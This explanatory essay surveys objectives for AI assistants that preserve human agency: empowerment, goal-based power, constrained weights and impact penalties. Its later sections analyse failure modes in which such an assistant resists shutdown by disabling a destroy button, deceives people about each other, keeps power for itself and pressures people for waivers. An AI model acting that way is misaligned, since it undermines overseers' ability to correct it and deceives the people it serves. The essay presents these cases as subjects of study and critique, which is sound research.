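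## What counting options leaves out

People often choose to have fewer options, and Myers and colleagues give the example of a family having a child. Suppose a couple can travel to any of 16 places and visit them all equally often. With a baby, only two of these are practical, so their choice of holiday falls from 4 bits to 1 bit each year. An assistant that maximises the couple's empowerment therefore has a reason to put the decision off, for instance by being slow to book an appointment at a fertility clinic.

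One reply is that parenthood also opens up options, such as teaching a daughter to swim. Whether these make up for the lost holidays depends on how finely the designer has divided up the states of the world, not on what the couple wants. Effective empowerment works better for some couples because it counts only what people actually do. If a couple goes to the same lake every summer, the other 15 places add nothing to their effective empowerment, so they lose nothing when the baby arrives. But a couple who travel to all 16 would still lose 3 bits a year, and to help them the assistant has to know that they want a child. The best solution is probably for the assistant to follow what it has learned about people's goals and rely on empowerment where it has learned little.

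### Control at someone else's expense

An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment also ignores everyone else's. Myers and colleagues warn that designers must choose carefully whom to empower, because changing one sign in the assistant's objective could train it to minimise an opponent's empowerment. An assistant can also harm others when nobody intends it to. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work.

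Their model has an assistant, a user it serves and a bystander who shares the same space. Let $J_U(\pi)$ and $J_B(\pi)$ be the effective empowerment of the user and the bystander, added up over time with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The assistant learns a policy $\pi_A$ that makes $J_U$ as large as possible. The bystander disempowerment it causes is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

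where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same place with the same two people. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander can depend on the reference assistant it is compared with. Suppose a box traps the bystander in a corner and the assistant never moves it. The assistant has taken nothing away compared with one that does nothing, but it has disempowered the bystander compared with one that moves boxes at random and so might free them by luck. Yang and colleagues use the random assistant as their reference, and in one of the layouts they examined closely, the trained assistant learned to leave the bystander trapped like this.

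They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if, relative to the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the discounted number of extra times the assistant takes such actions, and let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The assistant then disempowers the bystander whenever

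$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

For example, 20 extra trade-offs that each take away at least 0.1 bits remove at least 2 bits in total, which outweighs gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere. This result is nearly true by definition, because $\epsilon$ covers every offsetting effect. But it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant chooses trade-offs, and therefore on its objective as well as its surroundings.

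Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes, using 100 for each of four levels of capability. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, which moved somewhere else when they reached it. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another worked toward the user's goal. The bystander was worse off than with the reference assistant in the following share of grids:

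| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Works toward the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Making the empowerment-maximising assistant more capable, by letting it move any box instead of only those next to it, lowered the rate from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

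The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps mattered most for the assistant that worked toward the user's goal, which repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant probably had less reason to do this, because it estimated the user's control by assuming that the bystander would move at random.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If any decrease counts, as in the definition, an assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them would score about 50%. Only the 96% figure is far above that. The estimates are also cruder than the definition, because they measure how much a person's next move changes their position three steps later if everyone moves at random.

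The problem isn't unique to empowerment. The assistant that worked toward the user's goal had a higher rate of disempowering the bystander in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 further layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. This approach also requires someone to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

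Goal inference has a similar problem when an assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to humans with different reward functions. The assistant maximises some combination of these, such as their sum, but each human cares only about their own, so they may gain by misleading the assistant. Suppose two flatmates want the heating at 18 and 22 degrees, and the assistant sets it to the average of what they ask for. If the first asks honestly for 18, the second can get 22 by asking for 26.

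Fickinger and colleagues apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. If people care mainly about what the assistant does after it has watched them, no deterministic rule can give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show how to avoid this problem. People reveal what they want if they earn enough of the reward through their own work, because misrepresenting their preferences would mean doing the wrong work. An assistant that serves several people therefore has a reason to leave them some of the work, even if none of them enjoys it.

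### Counting goals instead of states

A person can influence what happens without getting what they want. Suppose an assistant swaps the signs on four doors so that all are wrong. Someone who picks a door by its sign still determines which room they enter, so their actions carry 2 bits of information about the result, but they never reach the room they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that a person who can attain many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain any of their goals.

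Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore propose measuring goals directly. They revised the formulas in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, and this section describes the later version. Their measure, goal-based power, defines a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which they own a flat. The assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act, mistakes included, if they were pursuing each one, but it never guesses which goal they have.

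The first step is to calculate the person's capability for each goal $g$ in state $s$:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $C = 0$ if the world has reached an end state outside $g$. This is the chance that the person would attain the goal, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. If a flat is one step away, $\gamma_h = 0.99$, and there is a 10% chance that they would make a mistake and lose it, their capability is 0.89.

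The second step combines the capabilities into the person's power, in bits:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Somebody who could be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. A switch that affects no goal adds nothing. Raising each capability to the power $\zeta$ makes unreliable ones count for less. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1 and recommend 2. Ignoring delay, a person with four working doors to four rooms they might want has 2 bits. If they end up in the same room whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If a button sends them to one of the four rooms at random, each capability is 1/4 and, with $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(4/16) = -2$ bits. Empowerment is 0 in both of the last two cases.

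Most of this form follows from axioms. One axiom is that every goal counts in the same way, whatever its label. Another is that a goal the person could attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives them more power. With two more technical axioms, these mean that the measure must add up some function of each capability. A preference for reliability makes the function curve upward, so that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the person's power. The function must be a power of $C$ because an equal delay to every goal should not change how situations rank. The logarithm makes independent choices add up, so somebody who can choose any of four rooms and, separately, any of eight temperatures has $2 + 3 = 5$ bits.

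The axioms for capability itself allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest.

### Long menus and bad options

A long list of options can overwhelm people. Maximum empowerment never falls when the assistant adds an option, because it assumes that the person makes the best possible use of the options. Effective empowerment has much the same problem, since it counts even random choices as influence. Goal-based power can fall when the assistant adds an option, because it allows for the person's mistakes.

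Suppose a noisily rational person wants one item out of $k$, which is worth 1 to them, and the others are worth 0. They pick the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Heitzig and Potham show that their power is greatest when the menu has about

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

items. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the results are:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-based power | Maximum empowerment |
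|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many items as it could. This one would offer six, or 19 to a more reliable person with $\beta = 3$.

The exact numbers are only a rough guide for designers. In this model, every wrong item is equally tempting, so a jumbled list of 50 pension funds is as confusing as one the person can sort by fees. The measure also scores a menu of more than 40 items below having no choice at all, a ranking few people would accept.

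Goal-based power is less of an improvement when options differ in worth. Since every goal counts equally, eight jobs that a person would hate add more to their power than four they would enjoy. One reply is that many of the worst states also leave people unable to attain much, so the assistant avoids them anyway. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a pill that puts somebody into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes all the others. If the person can normally attain about 100 goals and the assistant is patient (its own discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 0.99), the assistant hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. This reply doesn't cover states that are bad for other reasons, such as constant mild pain, which may leave somebody able to attain everything they could before.

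The assistant could also give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest learning the weights by Bayesian updating, which would place the assistant somewhere between pure empowerment and an assistance game. The weighting would help the couple who want a child, but the assistant could then be wrong about what people want, which is the risk empowerment was supposed to avoid.

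Leaving out explicit weights doesn't make the measure neutral, because the list of goals weights them implicitly. If it has 20 entries for flats in different neighbourhoods and one for being free of debt, flats count 20 times as much. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges the problem and suggests treating each state as a goal, but the result still depends on how the designer divides up the states, as it does with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, also warn that an assistant with this kind of objective could manipulate the choice of its own goal list. They don't claim that empowerment or goal-based power is a safe objective by itself.

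### Adding up power across people and time

When several people are affected, the assistant combines their power into a total:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger $\xi$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. People with little power contribute the largest terms to the sum, so the assistant raises $P$ most by helping them. This form follows mainly from two requirements: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, and delaying everyone's goals equally must not change how situations rank.

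Suppose $\xi = 1$ and a user and a bystander have 2 bits each, so $P = 1$. If the assistant raised the user to 4 bits by cutting the bystander to 1, their total would rise from 4 bits to 5, but $P$ would fall to 0.83, so the assistant would prefer not to. The formula also limits how far one person's gains can make up for another's loss.

The assistant then looks ahead. Let $D_k = 2^{-\eta P}$, with $P$ taken $k$ steps from now, so that $D_k$ is larger when people will have less power. The assistant scores the present state by

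$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[(D_0 + \gamma_r D_1 + \gamma_r^2 D_2 + \dots)^{\rho}\right]$$

where $\eta$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that set how strongly it avoids uneven and uncertain power. For example, it prefers two steps at 2 bits to one at 1 bit and one at 3. It doesn't maximise $L$ outright, but takes actions with a higher score more often. Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some important aspects of power, which an assistant that pushed $L$ to its limit might destroy.

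This total protects bystanders in principle, but to use it the assistant would have to know who its actions affect and how each of those people would pursue every goal on the list. People can't mislead this assistant by exaggerating what they want, as the flatmate did with the heating, but they might get more of its help by hiding what they are able to do.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated human and their goal, and only the robot could fetch the key. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way to let the human pass. Nobody had told it where the human was going or rewarded it for stepping aside. The robot removed an obstacle and left the rest to the human, but this result doesn't favour goal-based power over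 empowerment. An assistant trained to maximise ordinary empowerment would probably have done the same, because opening the door also gives the human more squares to reach.

### Resisting shutdown and misleading people

Heitzig and Potham prove that their assistant would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it. In their model, a person can attain roughly $y$ goals with the assistant's help and $x$ without it. A working pause button adds about one goal, because the person can now also choose whether the assistant runs. But the assistant expects them to press it with probability $p$ at each step, and while it is paused they lose $y - x$ goals. If $x$ and $y$ are large, the assistant prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled when

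$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y-x) < 1$$

If the assistant raises the person from 90 goals to 100, it allows pausing as long as $p$ is below about 10%. A destroy button also adds a goal, but the loss is permanent. With the same numbers, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of a pause at each step, the assistant leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that it is used is below about 0.09% per step.

This resistance seems like a serious drawback, though Heitzig and Potham are not sure it is a defect, because the assistant resists only when being shut down would lower people's total power. The more the assistant expects people to press the shutdown button, the more reason it has to disable the button. In the off-switch game, a person who reaches for the switch gives the assistant evidence that its plan is bad. Heitzig and Potham's assistant forms no beliefs about what people want, so it treats the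 press as just another possible action.

The calculation also relies on the assistant's estimate of how much it helps. Suppose it believes that people can attain 100 goals with it and 90 without it, when they can actually attain 90 with it and 100 without it. It will then disable the destroy button when people most need that button. A separate shutdown module of the kind Carey proposed would help, but this assistant would have a reason to remove it.

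Elsewhere, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests making the assistant assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimise people's power. This may partly remedy the problem, because an assistant that took this risk into account should value a working destroy button more, though Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how much.

This assistant treats the couple's decision to have a child much like the destroy button. If its list of goals has one entry for parenthood and many for holidays, the option of having a child adds one goal, but using that option removes several for years. The assistant may then prefer to take the option away if it predicts that the couple will probably use it. (In Heitzig and Potham's model of repeated confirmation, the assistant does eventually obey, but the model doesn't count anything that happens afterwards.) So goal-based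 power doesn't fully resolve the family example either, unless the designer lists the goals that a child makes possible or gives parenthood a larger weight.

The assistant may also end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine an assistant that opens boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. Only the assistant can read the labels on most of them. It hands over the switches whose labels the human can read, keeps the rest, and moves on to the next box, because passing on switches the human can't use would only slow it down.

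Heitzig and Potham also admit that the assistant might give people false beliefs about each other. In one example, two people each choose whether to insist or give way. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance of attaining their goal, and if both give way, each has a 3/4 chance. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. With correct beliefs, one insists and the other gives way. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will insist, both give way. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this raises $P$ from −3.3 to −1.8 bits, so the assistant prefers to deceive them.

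*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's use of language models, counts an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it distorts a person's beliefs about reality, makes their value judgments less authentic or leads them to act against their values. By that definition, the assistant has disempowered both people, though both might be glad of the result, or at least the one who would otherwise have had a 1/3 chance.

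Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the assistant expects those others to do. This would discourage the lie in the example, but it wouldn't cover false beliefs about other things, such as how well a person could manage without the assistant.

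## Human agency as a weighted term or a hard constraint

A designer who wants an assistant to be useful and to protect the person's agency, meaning their ability to make choices that take effect, has three main options. The designer can give agency a weight in the objective (for example, by adding a penalty for reducing it), require a minimum level of it, or rank it above everything else.

Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the person and leaves them 1 bit of choice, while plan B is worth 8 and leaves them 3 bits. With a weight of $w$ per bit, A scores $10 + w$ and B scores $8 + 3w$, so the assistant chooses B if $w$ is above 1. If A were worth 1,000, $w$ would have to be above 496. A 2-bit minimum rules out A whatever it is worth. Ranking plans by agency first also rules out A, but it would make the assistant prefer a worthless plan C to plan B if C left 3.1 bits.

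| Design | A worth 10 | A worth 1,000 | A worth 10, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 per bit | B | A | B |
| Minimum of 2 bits | B | B | B |
| Agency ranked first | B | B | C |

Du and colleagues' assistant uses the first design, since its reward includes the human's empowerment multiplied by a chosen weight. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) combines the first two designs in a chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot drafts several replies and picks the highest-scoring one. In the score, support for the user's autonomy has a weight of 1, general supportiveness 0.35, the risk of dependency −1 and the risk of coercion −1.25. Risk also has a ceiling, which depends on how vulnerable the user seems.

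The average score was 0.25 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. About four-fifths of this gain came from less coercive replies, and only 0.02 came from support for autonomy. The models that scored the replies had also helped select them, so some improvement was almost inevitable. One person also compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14.

### When a weight and a minimum agree

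Constrained reinforcement learning is the standard way to express a minimum. The assistant looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward $V_0(\pi)$ among those whose average agency $V_1(\pi)$ is at least $c$. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the usual methods turn this back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

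$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_0(\pi) + \lambda\,(V_1(\pi) - c)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier set by the algorithm, not the designer. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while agency is below the minimum and lowers it when agency is above the minimum.

In the example, the right multiplier is 1, because A and B then tie at 11 (before subtracting $\lambda c$, which is the same for both). If the assistant can mix plans, the best mix is to choose each half the time, for an average of 2 bits and a reward of 9. This meets the minimum on average and earns more reward than always choosing B. At a weight of 1 this mix is optimal, but so is every other mix, so the weight doesn't determine which one the assistant uses. At a lower weight the assistant always chooses A, and at a higher one it always chooses B.

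Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this can happen in very simple tasks. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is optimal, but no fixed weights reliably lead the agent to do this. They instead keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent works, so that it switches between policies. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every minimum, if some policy exceeds them all, and that the reward is close to the best possible.

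But an average may not be what the person needs. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes by 0.3 for every bit above or below the minimum. The assistant chooses A four times, then alternates between B and A. If A is worth 1,000, the assistant chooses A 1,654 times before it first chooses B. This might be acceptable for a small decision that comes up every hour, but not for locking up someone's savings for five years.

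Plan A is excluded every time only if the minimum applies to each run separately. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method intended to do this by setting the reward to minus infinity once the agent breaches the limit.

When the assistant can't mix plans, there may be no weight that gives the same result as the minimum. Suppose plan D is worth 8.5 and leaves 2 bits. With a 2-bit minimum, the assistant chooses D over B. But D outscores A only if the weight is above 1.5, and B only if the weight is below 0.5, so no weight selects D. If D were worth 9.5, any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 would select it.

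Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the right fixed weight always works in convex problems. A problem is convex, roughly, if a blend of two solutions is never worse than the average of the two. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. In one of their tests, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried came that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt means training the model again.

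### High stakes, bad measurements and impossible minimums

The main objection to a weight is that a large enough reward can override it. Whether this is bad depends on whether the reward is real. Suppose A appears to be worth 1,000 but is sometimes worth nothing, and each bit of choice is worth 2 to the person. Choosing A is then better on average if the chance that the reward is real is above 1.2%. If A instead loses 1,000 whenever the reward isn't real, that chance must be above 50.6%. A minimum therefore makes most sense when an apparent windfall could be a disaster, as with an investment scam.

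Ramirez and colleagues also argue that it's easy to relax a weighted requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering the weight from 2 to 0.9 looks like routine tuning, but it makes the assistant switch from B to A. If the requirement is a stated minimum instead, lowering it from 2 bits to 1 is a visible change that people can object to. They recommend weights for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

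A minimum depends on accurate measurement. If the assistant wrongly thinks that the bank allows early withdrawals, it may credit A with 2 bits instead of 1. Plan A then meets the 2-bit minimum and is chosen, although an assistant with a weight of 3 would still choose B, by 17 to 16. If a smaller error credits A with 1.9 bits, the minimum still excludes A, but an assistant with a weight of 1.5 would now choose it. The designer could add a safety margin by requiring, say, 2.5 measured bits. The margin matters more when the assistant searches through thousands of plans, because some of the most attractive ones will pass only through measurement error.

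A single number can also hide what the person has lost. A choice among eight restaurants counts as 3 bits, but it doesn't make up for losing access to one's savings. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting several measures of agency instead of one score. It adds that in high-stakes cases, good average performance shouldn't compensate for severe failures of autonomy, consent or reversibility. That suggests setting a separate minimum for each kind of choice that matters.

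Adding minimums makes it more likely that no plan will meet them all. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that even the seemingly modest rule that human power must never decrease can be impossible to meet. For example, someone with a progressive illness may lose options whatever the assistant does. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates an impossible constraint. If nobody responds to this sign, the assistant gives less and less weight to everything else and ends up behaving as if agency ranked first.

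It also matters when the designer checks the minimum. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an assistant that can only give advice. The person follows the advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and each message can increase their reliance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades and $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds it. With $\delta = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an assistant that starts with 10% influence has 69% after ten messages. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee no matter what the adviser says, and proves that a limit on influence checked only at deployment gives no useful bound on how much power they lose. A cap that applies throughout does bound this loss, but it doesn't undo the effects of advice the person has already followed.

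### Penalties for side effects

One way to avoid impossible minimums is to compare what the assistant does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Impact measures, which researchers developed to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage, often do this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a weighted penalty from the task reward. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

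$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is the baseline for comparison, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. The penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can restore the baseline, is already at its maximum after one broken vase, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing.

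Krakovna and colleagues explicitly prefer a weight to a constraint. An agent crossing a room should avoid breaking a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the person wanted it. With a weight, the agent can still break the eggs, and it can go around the vase because the detour takes little time. The same weight would let it break the vase if the person were in enough of a hurry.

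The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop someone eating it, because eating is irreversible. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, as long as the agent also accounts for delayed effects.

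Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at how well the agent could pursue other goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward it could collect under an auxiliary reward function $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

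In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent most side effects. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise the agent could avoid being shut down without being penalized. When the penalty's weight was too low, side effects returned, and when it was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

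Both measures track the agent's abilities rather than the person's. An assistant that changed someone's account password and kept the new one secret would have the same options as before, so it might receive no penalty. To protect the person, the designer would have to measure the person's abilities instead.

More recent evidence suggests that penalties also reduce useful help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising this harm cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

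### Priorities that nothing can outbid

A formula can also protect people up to a point and then allow trade-offs. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes the axiom that, for some losses of power, no gain to an equally powerful person can make up the difference. In its formula, someone with $I$ bits of goal-based power adds $2^{-\xi I}$ to a total that the assistant tries to keep small. Cutting a person from 1 bit to 0 adds $1 - 2^{-\xi}$ to the total. Giving unlimited power to somebody else who has 1 bit removes only $2^{-\xi}$. So gains to $k$ such people can never justify the loss if

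$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

With $\xi = 3$, the assistant would not take away the first person's last bit for any gain to seven others, but it would do so for a fairly small gain to eight others, from 1 bit each to just over 2.

Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on non-Archimedean utilities, want a priority that no amount of other value can outweigh, and they apply it to shutdown instructions. Suppose an assistant gets a bonus of 25 for following the instruction but could ignore it and complete tasks worth 10 each. The bonus outweighs two tasks but not three, so a finite bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding it to every option leaves the assistant unable to tell a good option from a bad one.

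Their solution is a lexicographic utility. The assistant first compares options on whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if the options tie. Such a utility is non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of gain on the task can outweigh following the shutdown instruction.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar ordering from ordinary weights. The assistant has five objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ have gaps large enough that lower objectives can't outbid higher ones. For waiting, the condition is

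$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task reward. This works only because the reward has a limit. Likewise, in the original example, a designer who knew that no plan could be worth more than 1,000 could set the weight at 500, and A would never beat B.

Nayebi proves that in a single round this assistant always waits for approval when it can. If it has learned the objectives imperfectly, the bound on the chance of a failure grows in proportion to the error. The result for several rounds is much weaker. Its conditions can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/11, so the assistant must give the future very little weight. Even then, with $\gamma = 0.09$, the bound on the chance of a failure is about 17,000 times looser for five rounds than for one.

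Human control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be fully open to correction and still leave the person worse off on average. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the person switches the assistant off whenever its action would do more harm than good.

The main objection to a strict ranking is that a tiny risk to a higher-ranked value can override everything ranked below it. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an assistant that ranks "do not kill" first and is told to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the assistant may refuse. Similarly, an assistant that ranked agency first would reject plan B and do nothing if plan B carried even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a single option.

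They think that shutdown instructions avoid most of this problem, because it is fairly clear what "shut down" means and engineers can prepare for the consequences. Agency is harder, since it comes in degrees and the assistant can only estimate it. A designer could give top priority to a yes-or-no condition, such as "leave at least 2 bits". But the chance of falling below 2 bits is never exactly zero, so the designer would have to decide how much risk to accept, which brings back a trade-off.

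### Whether the person can waive the limit

A minimum can also forbid help that the person has asked for. Suppose someone has compared the accounts, decided against buying a flat, and wants to lock up their savings. An assistant that must leave them 2 bits of choice would refuse, even though they could do it themselves at the bank. If the minimum is meant to protect this person's agency, it seems odd to enforce it against their considered decision.

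The proposals differ on whether a person can waive the approval requirement. In Nayebi's proposal they can't, because the assistant loses its largest reward whenever it acts without approval, even if the person has told it not to ask. The person can still approve the five-year account when the assistant asks. In Benavoli and colleagues' proposal, the assistant's top priority is to follow the person's current shutdown instruction, so the person can change what that priority requires by changing the instruction. This protects the person's command but not any particular set of options.

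Heitzig and Potham's assistant may ask for confirmation before it obeys. In their model, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and makes the same kind of mistake when confirming. If each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1%, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. The chance that the assistant carries out the wrong order then falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Asking for confirmation would be a sensible way to handle a waiver, although it protects only against slips, not against a bad decision that the person would confirm every time.

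If the person can waive the minimum, it becomes a rule about consent. The assistant can't choose plan A on its own initiative, however good the plan looks. The waiver should probably be explicit and specific, like the permission that OpenAI's Model Spec requires for burdensome side effects. The person should be able to withdraw it before the assistant acts, but once the money is locked up, withdrawing the waiver no longer helps.

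The assistant also has a reason to seek the waiver. In the example, permission to choose A instead of B raises its reward by 2, or by 992 if A is worth 1,000, so it may gain by exaggerating the interest or asking again until the person gives in. Ranking truthfulness above the task, as Nayebi does, would discourage exaggeration but wouldn't stop the assistant from asking repeatedly or mentioning only the facts that favour A. The designer would therefore need a separate limit on how it asks.

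## How help changes what the person can do later

A minimum of 2 bits of choice protects what a person could do with their current ability. But ability changes with practice, and an assistant that takes over a person's task also takes away their practice. Most of the models so far treat ability as fixed, so an assistant that plans with them counts the mistakes it prevents today but not the ones the person will make later because they are out of practice.

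The remedy is to make competence, meaning how well the person can do the task without the assistant, part of the state.

### Competence as part of the state

Suppose a task comes up once a round. The assistant always scores 0.8 on it, and the person scores whatever their competence $c$ is, starting at 0.6. Doing the task closes a fifth of the gap between their competence and 1, and delegating it removes a tenth of their competence:

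$$c_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} c + 0.2\,(1-c) & \text{if the person does the task} \\ 0.9\,c & \text{if the assistant does it} \end{cases}$$

| Rounds | Total score, person does every task | Total score, assistant does every task | Final competence with practice | Final competence with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
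| 20 | 18.0 | 16.0 | over 0.99 | 0.07 |

An assistant that treats competence as fixed at 0.6 would take over in every row. It would expect to beat the person by 2 points over ten rounds, but the person would have done slightly better alone. The person scores less than the assistant in each of the first four rounds, then improves enough with practice for their total to catch up in the ninth.

When the model's state includes the person's competence, whether the assistant should take over a task depends on how far ahead it plans. If the rounds never end and the assistant discounts each successive round by a factor $\gamma$, permanently leaving the task to the person is better than permanently taking it over when $\gamma$ is above 5/6.

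The answer also depends on whether the assistant is always available. Suppose the assistant is missing from some rounds at random, and the person has to do the task in those rounds. Over eight rounds, delegation loses its narrow lead if the assistant is missing more than about 2% of the time. Over five rounds, delegation keeps its lead until the assistant is missing about 30% of the time. Losing the assistant permanently does more damage. If it disappears halfway through the ten rounds, someone who had delegated everything ends up with 6.8 points instead of 8.2.

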